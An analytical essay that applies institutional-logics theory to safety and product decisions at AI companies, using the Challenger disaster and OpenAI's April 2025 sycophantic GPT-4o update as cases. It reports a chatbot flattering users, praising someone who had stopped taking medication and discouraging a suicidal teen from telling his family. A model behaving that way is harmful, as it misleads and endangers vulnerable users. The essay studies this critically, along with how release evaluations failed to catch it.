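# Safety research and product work inside AI companies: do they run on different institutional logics?

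## What an institutional logic is, and how to test for two of them in one company

At companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, every release involves both safety researchers and product staff. Safety researchers look for ways a model could do harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by misleading its users. Product staff turn the same model into something people use and pay for, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Both groups produce evidence about the model, and the company has to decide what to do with it. Some safety findings (test scores, observations or expert judgements that point to possible harm) lead the company to change its plans, while others have no effect.

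The sociological concept of an institutional logic might explain the difference. An institutional logic is a shared set of assumptions, values and practices from which people in a setting learn what counts as a good reason and a proper decision. If safety researchers and product staff work under different logics, a warning that counts as a good reason among the researchers may not count as one among the people who decide on a launch. The concept is easy to overuse, because companies also ignore warnings for more ordinary reasons, and noticing that safety people and product people talk differently isn't enough to rule those out.

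### How a model reaches the public

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, which gives it broad abilities. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of answers, which come from people or other AI models, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. The company makes choices at every step, though much of the work looks purely technical. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list some of these choices: who rates the answers and under what guidelines, which principles and benchmarks to adopt, which harms to prioritize, and who is accountable.

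Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff run the model on fixed sets of questions, and testers try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Product teams run A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare how those users behave. Some tests are blocking evaluations, meaning that a failure stops the release. Others only track progress, and a bad score doesn't require anyone to act. Executives or a committee then decide whether to release the model, and staff monitor and revise it afterwards. With a major release, the company usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests that staff ran on it, the results and the safeguards. The card, which the company writes itself, is good evidence of what the company tested and chose to report, but poor evidence of who argued for what.

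An AI system can pass every test and still be unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark score is a property of one component, while safety depends on how models, people, incentives and procedures interact. Accidents happen even in systems where every part met its specification. So someone always has to judge whether the system is safe, beyond what the scores show, and the question is what standard they should use.

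### Where the concept comes from

Robert Alford and Roger Friedland introduced the term "institutional logic" in 1985 and developed it in a 1991 essay. Thornton and Ocasio (2008) explain in *Institutional Logics* that the essay treats Western society as several institutional orders: the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the family and religion. Each order has a central logic, from which people draw their goals and the words they use to justify them. For example, a parent who billed the children for dinner would be applying the market's logic where everyone expects the family's. The calculation would be rational, but the family would not accept it as a reason to charge the children.

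Most later researchers use the definition that Patricia Thornton and William Ocasio gave in a 1999 study. Institutional logics are "the socially constructed, historical patterns of material practices, assumptions, values, beliefs, and rules" by which people earn their living, organise their time and make sense of what they do. People tend to forget the "material practices". Because a logic includes these as well as attitudes, it should be visible in who gets promoted, whose signature a decision needs and what fills meeting agendas.

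Thornton and Ocasio drew their evidence from US college publishing between 1958 and 1990. In the earlier part of that period, most houses worked under what they call an editorial logic. Publishers saw their work as a profession, and authority lay with a founder who was also an editor. Editors focused on their authors, the firm grew by cultivating them, and owners kept their capital in the firm. Under the market logic that followed, publishing was a business, and authority lay with a chief executive at the top of a corporate hierarchy. Executives focused on competitors, firms grew by buying other firms, and capital went wherever the return was best.

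Thornton and Ocasio's findings count against the view that a change of logic is only a new name for a change in economic conditions, with publishers reacting to fiercer competition. They report that competition for resources was greater in the editorial period but had less effect on what firms did. In the abstracts posted with *The Price of Admission*, Thornton reports more specifically that competition in the product market raised a publisher's risk of acquisition in the market period but not in the editorial period. *The Institutional Logics Perspective* (Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury, 2015) adds that acquisitions were equally common under both logics, but their meaning and consequences differed.

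This is the best reasoning in the literature. It shows that a convincing case for a logic needs evidence that behaviour changes even when material conditions stay fixed or favour the opposite change. But the statistical models use time periods to stand in for logics, so the results could reflect anything else that changed between the periods and was not controlled for. Thornton's analyses control for firm age, size, competition and some economy-wide conditions. A few firms also never adopted the market logic, which counts against the view that a logic is a force nobody in the industry can resist.

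College publishing replaced one logic with another over decades, but AI companies would be a harder case because two logics would operate in the same company at the same time. The closest precedent in this literature is accounting. Thornton and Ocasio write that when accounting firms brought in management consultants, accountants' attention moved from checking whether a client's books were accurate to using them to identify consulting services the client might buy. One logic doesn't always take over. In the Canadian province of Alberta, physicians working under a professional logic and a government promoting businesslike health care ended up sharing power, each checking the other. Still, Thornton and colleagues find that the market logic has displaced or blended into professional logics in one domain after another. That gives only some reason to expect the same in AI companies.

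### Policy on paper, and practice

An AI company may have a safety team, a published safety policy and a system card for every model even if no safety logic shapes its decisions. The classic argument for this doubt is in *Institutionalized Organizations*, where Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures because the surrounding society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. Safety is one of their examples: once public opinion and the law treat an issue as serious and a profession forms around it, organisations bring in the profession and its programmes. These structures often conflict with efficiency. An organisation can keep both by letting daily work differ from the formal structure and not inspecting the difference too closely, which sociologists call decoupling.

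The people in a decoupled safety team may be working hard and in good faith on reports that never influence a decision. Kroll and colleagues describe a version in which staff come to treat risk management as an end in itself, and it no longer serves to reduce risk. From outside, such a team looks much like one that changes releases every month, so an observer can learn very little by counting teams and documents.

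The remaining approach is to look at decisions and work out which logic they follow. Sarkar and Faik adapt three methods from earlier research. In pattern matching, the analyst describes a pure version of each logic (who would have authority, what would count as a justification, what people would pay attention to) and checks which version the company's practice most resembles. In pattern deduction, as they use the term, the analyst decides beforehand which phrases belong to which logic, such as "return on investment" to the corporation or "fairness metrics" to the profession, and counts how often each appears in company documents. In pattern induction, the analyst starts with interviews and observation and derives the categories from what people say and do. Interview studies of ethics staff at technology companies work in roughly this way.

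If a company shows traces of two logics, the next question is whether it has what Sarkar and Faik call a hybrid logic or a hijacked one. In a hybrid logic, both logics shape decisions. Their example is a restaurant that employs disadvantaged young people under a government programme and also has to turn a profit. If it dropped either purpose, it would run differently. In a hijacked logic, people use the language of one logic while their decisions follow another. Word counts cannot distinguish the two, because every launch memo at a company could mention safety whether or not safety shaped its decisions.

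Sarkar and Faik propose a procedure for testing whether a company has two logics. The analyst first sets aside decisions where the second logic could not have applied, either because a law or standing procedure excludes it or because it makes no sense there, as with community consultation over a low-level numerical setting in the training code. For the remaining decisions, the analyst checks whether the second logic lasts or appears only on particular occasions, whether it reaches core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and whether the company has a working way to resolve conflicts between the logics. A safety review that continues even in the month when a competitor launches first would do well on all three checks.

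The list is sensible, but Sarkar and Faik apply it only to an invented case, a university that buys an AI tutoring system, and the analyst must still decide how much integration is enough. The difference between hijacking and decoupling matters when reading company policies. Decoupling is a gap between written policy and practice, but a company can follow its safety policy exactly and still be a case of hijacking if the people who wrote the policy made sure it would never stop anything.

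### Safety logic and product logic as ideal types

Pattern matching needs a pure version of each logic to match against. For an AI company the two would look something like this.

| | Safety logic | Product logic |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent serious harm, including kinds that nobody has seen yet | Get a useful model to many people and earn revenue from it |
| Evidence accepted | A worrying test score, one alarming transcript, an expert's unease, an argument about what a more capable model could do | A/B tests, user ratings, repeat use, sales |
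| Burden of proof | On those who want to release: show that the model is safe enough | On those who want to wait: show that the harm is real and large |
| Time horizon | Years, with future models in view | Weeks or months, with competitors' launches in view |
| Rewards | Credit for finding a flaw; standing among researchers | Credit for shipping and for growth |
| Audience | Other researchers, outside evaluators, regulators, people who may never use the product | Users, customers, investors |

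These are ideal types, which Thornton and Ocasio stress are deliberate simplifications to compare behavior against, not descriptions of it. They borrow an example that goes back to Max Weber, in which a man chopping wood may be earning a wage, heating his house or enjoying himself, and looks the same in each case. A researcher who runs one more test before launch may be looking for danger, gathering material to reassure customers, or both. Safety researchers may hold shares in their employer and want its products to succeed, and product managers may have children who use the chatbot and want it to be safe. It would therefore be a mistake to use the table to classify employees rather than their reasons for acting.

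The rows on evidence and burden of proof matter most, because any division of labour produces different aims, rewards and audiences. A hospital's surgeons and accountants differ on all three, but they may still agree completely on what would justify closing a ward. If two groups agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether those facts are a reason to stop, specialisation alone does not explain the disagreement.

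"Safety logic" may also not deserve the name. The current list of institutional orders has seven entries (family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation), and safety is not one of them. Sarkar and Faik mention a "safety logic" but never set out its elements, and Thornton and Ocasio warn against treating every shared way of thinking as an institutional logic. A real institutional logic is a source of legitimacy. A safety logic would most naturally draw its legitimacy from the profession, which has outside peers and its own standards of good work. We would then expect safety staff at rival companies to resemble each other more than they resemble product staff at their own company. If they do not, "team culture" is probably a better name for what they share.

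### Three rival explanations

The concept of institutional logics began as an argument against simpler explanations. Friedland (2012) recalled the 1991 essay as an attack on "interest and power as the only rubrics by which to parse the social". Interest and power are still the first explanations to check in any company, followed by uncertainty.

Take interest first. Perhaps leaders have one set of goals and weigh revenue against risk like anyone else. Suppose they act on a safety finding whenever

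*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability they give to the harm being real, *H* is what the harm would cost by their own reckoning, and *C* is the cost of acting. Put *H* at $200 million and *C*, a short delay, at $10 million. The leaders will then act on any finding that leaves them more than 5% sure. A finding that leaves them 3% sure gets no action, and no clash of cultures had any part in it. So a company that overrules a safety researcher has not thereby shown that it runs on a product logic.

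If this account is right, cheap fixes go through and expensive ones stall. The form of a finding and the department it comes from matter only to the extent that they change *p*. A test against the two-logics account would compare pairs of findings with similar stakes, credibility and cost, where one arrived as a metric and the other as an expert's judgement. If the metrics regularly get action and the judgements do not, weighing revenue against risk cannot fully explain the company's decisions. Such pairs are rare, but extreme cases are easier to find, such as a warning that leaders ignored although acting would have cost almost nothing, or an expensive precaution against a harm that would never have affected the company's accounts. The weakness of this explanation is that *H* includes reputation, and anyone who estimates its value after the event can make the inequality fit whatever happened.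 The estimate therefore has to come from what leaders knew and said beforehand.

A second explanation is power. Safety staff may convince everyone they speak to and still lose, because they have no vote on the release, or too few people and too little computing time to finish the work. If so, outcomes should follow decision rights. Giving the same team a veto should lead to action on more of its findings, even if nobody changes their mind. A reorganisation is therefore the most informative event to look for. A team that has the formal power to stop a release but does not use it, because its members feel that their kind of evidence would not justify doing so, is better evidence for a difference in logic than a team that gets outvoted. However, Thornton and Ocasio count sources of authority as part of a logic (the founder-editor in one, the chief executive in the other), so a defender of the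 theory could interpret any finding about power as a finding about logics. The test can distinguish the two explanations only if it treats authority as a separate variable.

The last rival explanation, and probably the one people inside companies would find most natural, is that safety findings are often less certain than product metrics. They concern rare events, future models, or behaviour that appeared a few times in a laboratory. An A/B test on a million users has a narrow margin of error, so a careful, unbiased decision-maker would give it more weight than the unease of five testers. This explanation predicts that safety findings gain influence as replication or larger samples make them more certain, and that weak product evidence is discounted as much as weak safety evidence. The second prediction distinguishes it from an explanation based on institutional logics. Executives approve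 plenty of features on a hunch about what users will like. If they accept a hunch about demand but insist on proof of danger, uncertainty alone does not explain their choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, where A/B results were favourable but testers had doubts, is an obvious place to look for this double standard.

A real decision could involve all three explanations. The two-logics account adds something only if they can't explain why disagreement persists once people share the facts, or why the company treats a finding differently once staff translate it into a different form. Checking this in a particular case requires knowing who found what, what form the evidence took, who could decide, what the company would have given up by acting, and what it did. Only a change in what the company trains, releases, restricts, funds or stops should count as action, because statements and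 new policy documents are too easy to produce.

### A trial run: the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had objected to launching in the predicted cold. Challenger is the standard story of technical staff warning managers who had a schedule to keep, so it is a good case for testing the accounts.

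The evidence that night was thin. Thiokol first recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch, and NASA questioned this. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes testimony from Thiokol's Allan McDonald on why the data looked inconclusive. The second-worst leak past a primary seal of that type had happened at about the highest launch temperature on record, and if cold caused the leaks, that flight should have been fine. The engineers could not prove that a cold launch was unsafe. Thiokol's managers, who all had technical backgrounds, went over the data again and approved the launch.

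Uncertainty explains much of this, but not why the doubt counted in favour of launching. Inconclusive data about a seal that keeps a rocket from exploding could equally have been a reason to wait for a warmer day. The launch went ahead because the rule required the engineers to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because nobody had flown at that temperature and the data that would have settled the question did not exist. In the table, this burden of proof belongs to the product logic.

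The Rogers Commission came close to a two-culture reading. It wrote that NASA "did not accept the judgment of its engineers" that the joint design was unacceptable, and that the agency played the problem down as it grew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with the same view and was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. She spent most of a decade in the archives, working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how reading the files changed her mind.

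Some of Vaughan's findings concern the meaning of particular words and phrases. The Commission had quoted a 1977 memo by the NASA technician Leon Ray as calling the joint design unacceptable. Vaughan found that Ray had written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and had listed changes that would be acceptable. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, had written in 1985 of "catastrophe", which was an official category of failure that included more than 700 other shuttle parts. Commission members took the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts as a sign of recklessness, but NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable and to record that they had done so, and the phrase therefore appeared on the charts for other components too.

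Her larger finding is that engineers and managers had made the earlier decisions together. After a flight with damaged O-rings, engineers would treat the damage as a sign of danger, analyse it, and conclude that the risk was acceptable. The next successful flight turned that conclusion into a precedent. This happened launch after launch, and Vaughan calls it the normalization of deviance. The engineers who drew up these risk assessments later opposed the launch in January 1986. Managers and engineers also shared a training. "We are all engineers by training," a NASA manager told her. They had a common professional outlook in which compromise between cost, schedule and safety was ordinary work.

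This counts heavily against a simple story of two cultures, but it doesn't restore any of the rival explanations in its plain form. Vaughan rejects the claim that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep a schedule, because they broke no rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Money still affected what they noticed. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachute failed sank and was expensive to replace, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". Cost seems to have influenced managers more through habits formed by earlier calculations than through a calculation made the night before the launch.

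The evidence on power is mixed. One engineer, asked why he had not done more to stop the Challenger launch, said he was "not of that grade structure". But the booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay, so people in their position could stop a flight when the engineering case was strong enough. Rank seems to have mattered most when the evidence was weak.

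Information also lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy. In NASA's formal pre-launch review, thick packs of charts and a day of argument at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and ambiguity disappeared first. The Rogers Commission thought the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan argues that everyone knew about the O-ring damage but no longer saw it as serious. On either account, escalation (passing a concern to people with the authority to stop the work) can remove what made a finding alarming, even if no one suppresses it.

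It is debatable how far to trust Vaughan's account. After reading her draft, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because he saw the danger and said so, and an explanation in which everyone conformed does not easily account for what made him different. The NASA and Thiokol staff who read the draft raised no other objection to its conclusions, but that is limited support, since the book cleared them of misconduct. The documents from before the accident are much better evidence because nobody wrote them with an inquiry in mind. The pattern also recurred under different managers before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined why NASA had kept flying with a known problem of falling foam, and why managers had judged the fatal foam strike harmless despite their engineers' concerns.

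The case suggests checking what an AI company's safety staff approved before, which none of the rival explanations called for. If the researchers who object to one release approved earlier models with the same weakness and on the same reasoning, they and the product staff probably share a standard and disagree about whether this model meets it. If the two groups followed different logics, the same kind of objection would recur from release to release, and decision-makers would set it aside on the same grounds each time.

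The findings also depend on whose accounts are heard. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch. The Commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify but none of those who had been in favour, so the hearings showed engineers on one side and managers on the other, when the engineers themselves had split. Accounts of AI companies can be distorted in the same way, because researchers who resign over a release tend to explain themselves in public, while colleagues who thought the release was fine seldom have a reason to.

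## OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. It flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Some of the company's testers had been uneasy about the update before the launch, but OpenAI released it because the A/B tests looked good.

Two accounts describe the decision from the inside. One is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. OpenAI admits the mistake but chose what to include. The other is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts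 agree on the main events but differ on one important detail.

### Four checks before a launch

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it had a routine for them. The post-mortem lists four kinds of check.

| Check | What staff looked at | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality | Staff weighed it against other results |
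| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced model designers who talked with it at length | Staff weighed it against other results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help | Stopped the launch |
| | Hallucination (made-up facts) and deception | Mostly went into a record of progress |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small group of real users | Staff weighed it against other results |

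OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but didn't make clear whether a bad result there would stop a launch.

The blocking evaluations mostly tested whether an attacker could trick the model into helping with a crime. A flattering model harms users who have done nothing wrong by giving them answers they like, so it could pass every blocking test. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the release process didn't include a test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

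### How the version called HH won

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals determine how the model ends up behaving. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good when staff tested it alone. Kroll and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a system fails even though every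 part meets its specification. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Engineers had built many candidates, each with a slightly different recipe, and the few that scored best on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The second result mattered because the share of people who returned each day or week had by then become an important measure for the product team.

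The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised the objection. One member told the reporters that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a different account in its post-mortem. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, that some testers were more worried about tone and style, and that some thought the model "felt" slightly off. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. Which one the decision-makers heard matters, because a vague feeling is easier to discount than a named fault that the company's own Model Spec discourages, which is a good reason to wait. If the Slack discussion happened as the employees described, the word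 "sycophancy" was dropped before the finding reached the decision-makers, much as the O-ring warnings before the Challenger launch lost detail at each level of review.

OpenAI framed the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when every number was favourable, and it chose to launch. Neither account names the person who approved the release, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists that person's identity among its open questions. The accounts also don't estimate what OpenAI would have lost by waiting. HH was one of a regular series of updates, and OpenAI hadn't planned to announce it in any detail, so holding it back would probably have meant losing some weeks of work and the rise in daily use that the A/B test had indicated.

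OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a cafe serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. In a more serious exchange cited by Georgetown Law, ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

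That previous version, called GG internally, was sycophantic too. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying, and GG, from late March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back any further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore reduced the sycophancy only as far as it could without giving up those gains, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using GG.

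The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking with the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Such cases can't establish how much the flattery contributed. HH was available for only a few days, so any flattery that contributed presumably came mostly from other versions, including the one OpenAI restored.

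### Research that the release process did not use

OpenAI had known for some time that people might become attached to its models. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) reported that the original GPT-4o system card had a section on emotional reliance, which described early testers using language that might indicate a bond with the model. Some outside testers of its voice mode had told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then studied emotional reliance with the MIT Media Lab, and the two groups had written up their main experiment by late March 2025, a month before HH launched. OpenAI conceded in its post-mortem that work on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its deployment process.

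In the first of the research's two halves, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as pet names or requests for emotional support. No person read the text. They compared a random sample of people who used the voice mode with "power users", who had been among the thousand heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. They also surveyed 2,333 people from the random sample and 1,743 power users, 4,076 in total. Only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The classifiers found most of the emotional signs rarely or never for most of the roughly 6,000 power users whose conversations were mainly in English. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all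 conversations.

The second half was a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished the trial.

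Voice had mixed effects, though the researchers had expected it to matter most. Time spent with the chatbot was a more consistent predictor. People who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, saw less of other people, and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale.

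This does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. People who had less contact with others at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more, so isolation probably explains some of the heavier use. The correlation between time spent and a decline in social contact was about 0.22, so time accounts for roughly 5% of the variation. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, more than 60% of recruits dropped out, and a month may be too short for such changes to show.

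The trial gives firmer evidence that a company can raise usage by changing a model's manner. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed, and because they were assigned at random, the design of the chatbot must have caused the difference. When usage time was held equal, the people with the engaging voice reported less loneliness and less dependence than those who typed. But this comparison leaves out any effect the voice had by making people talk longer, so it can't settle whether an engaging manner is harmless.

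This was awkward for OpenAI, which measured success partly by return visits. That metric counts a very heavy user as a success, but the heaviest users in the study were on average the worst off. The problem is hardly smaller if loneliness causes heavy use rather than the reverse, because the metric then improves when lonely people rely on the product more. Either way, HH's lead in daily return couldn't show whether people came back because the model was useful or because it flattered them. The study doesn't show that return visits are bad, though. Everyone in the trial had to come back daily, so participants differed in how long they spent with the chatbot, and daily return covers uses as different as asking for a recipe every evening and talking to a chatbot all night.

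Phang and colleagues warn of another weakness in A/B tests, which is that effects confined to a small group may disappear in an average over the whole platform. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test on 10,000 people, that would be seven. If an update raised that rate by half, the test would turn up three or four more cases, too few to notice.

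OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it pays attention to whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since people abandon useless tools, and a developer that ignored usage would know very little about its product. But the term is meaningful only if someone can distinguish healthy engagement from unhealthy engagement, and nothing in the release process could do that in April 2025.

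### The Replika debate

OpenAI's staff had argued about emotional dependence five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Replika, whose app let people create an AI friend, paid to use OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their AI friends. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts.

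Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, Krueger and some others argued that letting Replika use the model was risky, while their opponents argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

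The evidence in 2021 consisted of one researcher's tests, some forum posts and an argument about where companionship might lead, so it was no more quantitative than the doubts about HH. A change of policy still followed, though the Times does not establish that the warnings caused it. OpenAI must therefore have been able, in principle, to act on this kind of evidence. An obvious difference between the two cases is how much business OpenAI stood to lose. Losing Replika meant losing one customer, and Turley recalled that OpenAI's researchers at the time saw no reason to care whether people used their demonstrations. By 2025 OpenAI had its own chatbot, with 500 million weekly users, and anything that made it less engaging affected the main business.

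### Promises, GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", the reverse of what it had done with HH. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Outsiders could not check most of this. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not said what score a model needed for release.

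The clearest improvement came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. A model trained on a score will get better at it, so the early measurements on real traffic are more informative. They showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o and better at recognising mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

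Tests for emotional reliance took OpenAI longer. It wrote in the same card that its evaluations in this area still needed work, and it released GPT-5 without them. In October it introduced the tests along with an improved model, and ran them on the August version as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in deliberately difficult conversations, the August model stayed within the company's policy on emotional reliance only 51% of the time, and on psychosis, mania and delusions 27% of the time. The October model scored 98% and 93%. So OpenAI had released a model with serious behaviour problems that it had no test to detect, three months after promising to let behaviour problems block a launch. It later built the tests and fixed most of the problems they revealed.

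Some users disliked the safer model, which they found cold. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions. Users could now choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations, which would lift the ban that dated from the Replika years. (In August 2026 the company was still filtering graphic erotic content out of ChatGPT.)

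That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, which four people with access to the company's Slack described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The reporters quote none of the other goals, so we can't conclude from the memo that growth had pushed safety aside. But the declaration does show that the head of ChatGPT saw the safer model's weak appeal as an emergency, six months after the flattering update had embarrassed the company.

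### Whether behaviour tests now block launches

OpenAI released its next default model, which it described as more conversational than its predecessor, on 12 November 2025. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that tests for emotional reliance and mental health were by then part of the safety review before each release. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both than the October model. Early measurements on real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, though with low confidence, and a slight improvement on mental health. The decline in the tests was small, and the new model still did better than the one from August, so this was hardly a repeat of the April update. But OpenAI knowingly released a more engaging model that did worse on the test it had built to catch unhealthy engagement, and said that it would keep investigating.

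The drop was larger in the update of 6 August 2026. OpenAI now had a harder test, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation and tries to draw the model into breaking policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable messages on self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for the new one, a statistically significant decline. The share that broke the policy therefore tripled. OpenAI shipped the model anyway, noting that its online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm and promising to look into the discrepancy.

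This is a better argument than the one for HH, because the online experiments of 2026 measured harmful answers, while those of 2025 measured likes and return visits. The simulated users are also deliberately adversarial, and the new model still scored well above the May 2026 version of ChatGPT, which scored 0.852. But OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5.1 card that such online measurements have wide error bars, because bad responses are very rare and A/B tests are small. Such a test could easily miss a real increase in harmful answers, so finding none is only mildly reassuring.

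Neither release necessarily broke the promise of May 2025. A blocking evaluation needs a pass mark, and a model can score worse than its predecessor and still pass. But neither card gives a pass mark for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they are blocking evaluations with a low pass mark or progress measures under a new name. The August 2026 card also has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may well still test for it. Behaviour tests may have stopped other candidates. A version that failed a test and never shipped would leave no public trace, so the published cards may make the tests look weaker than they are.

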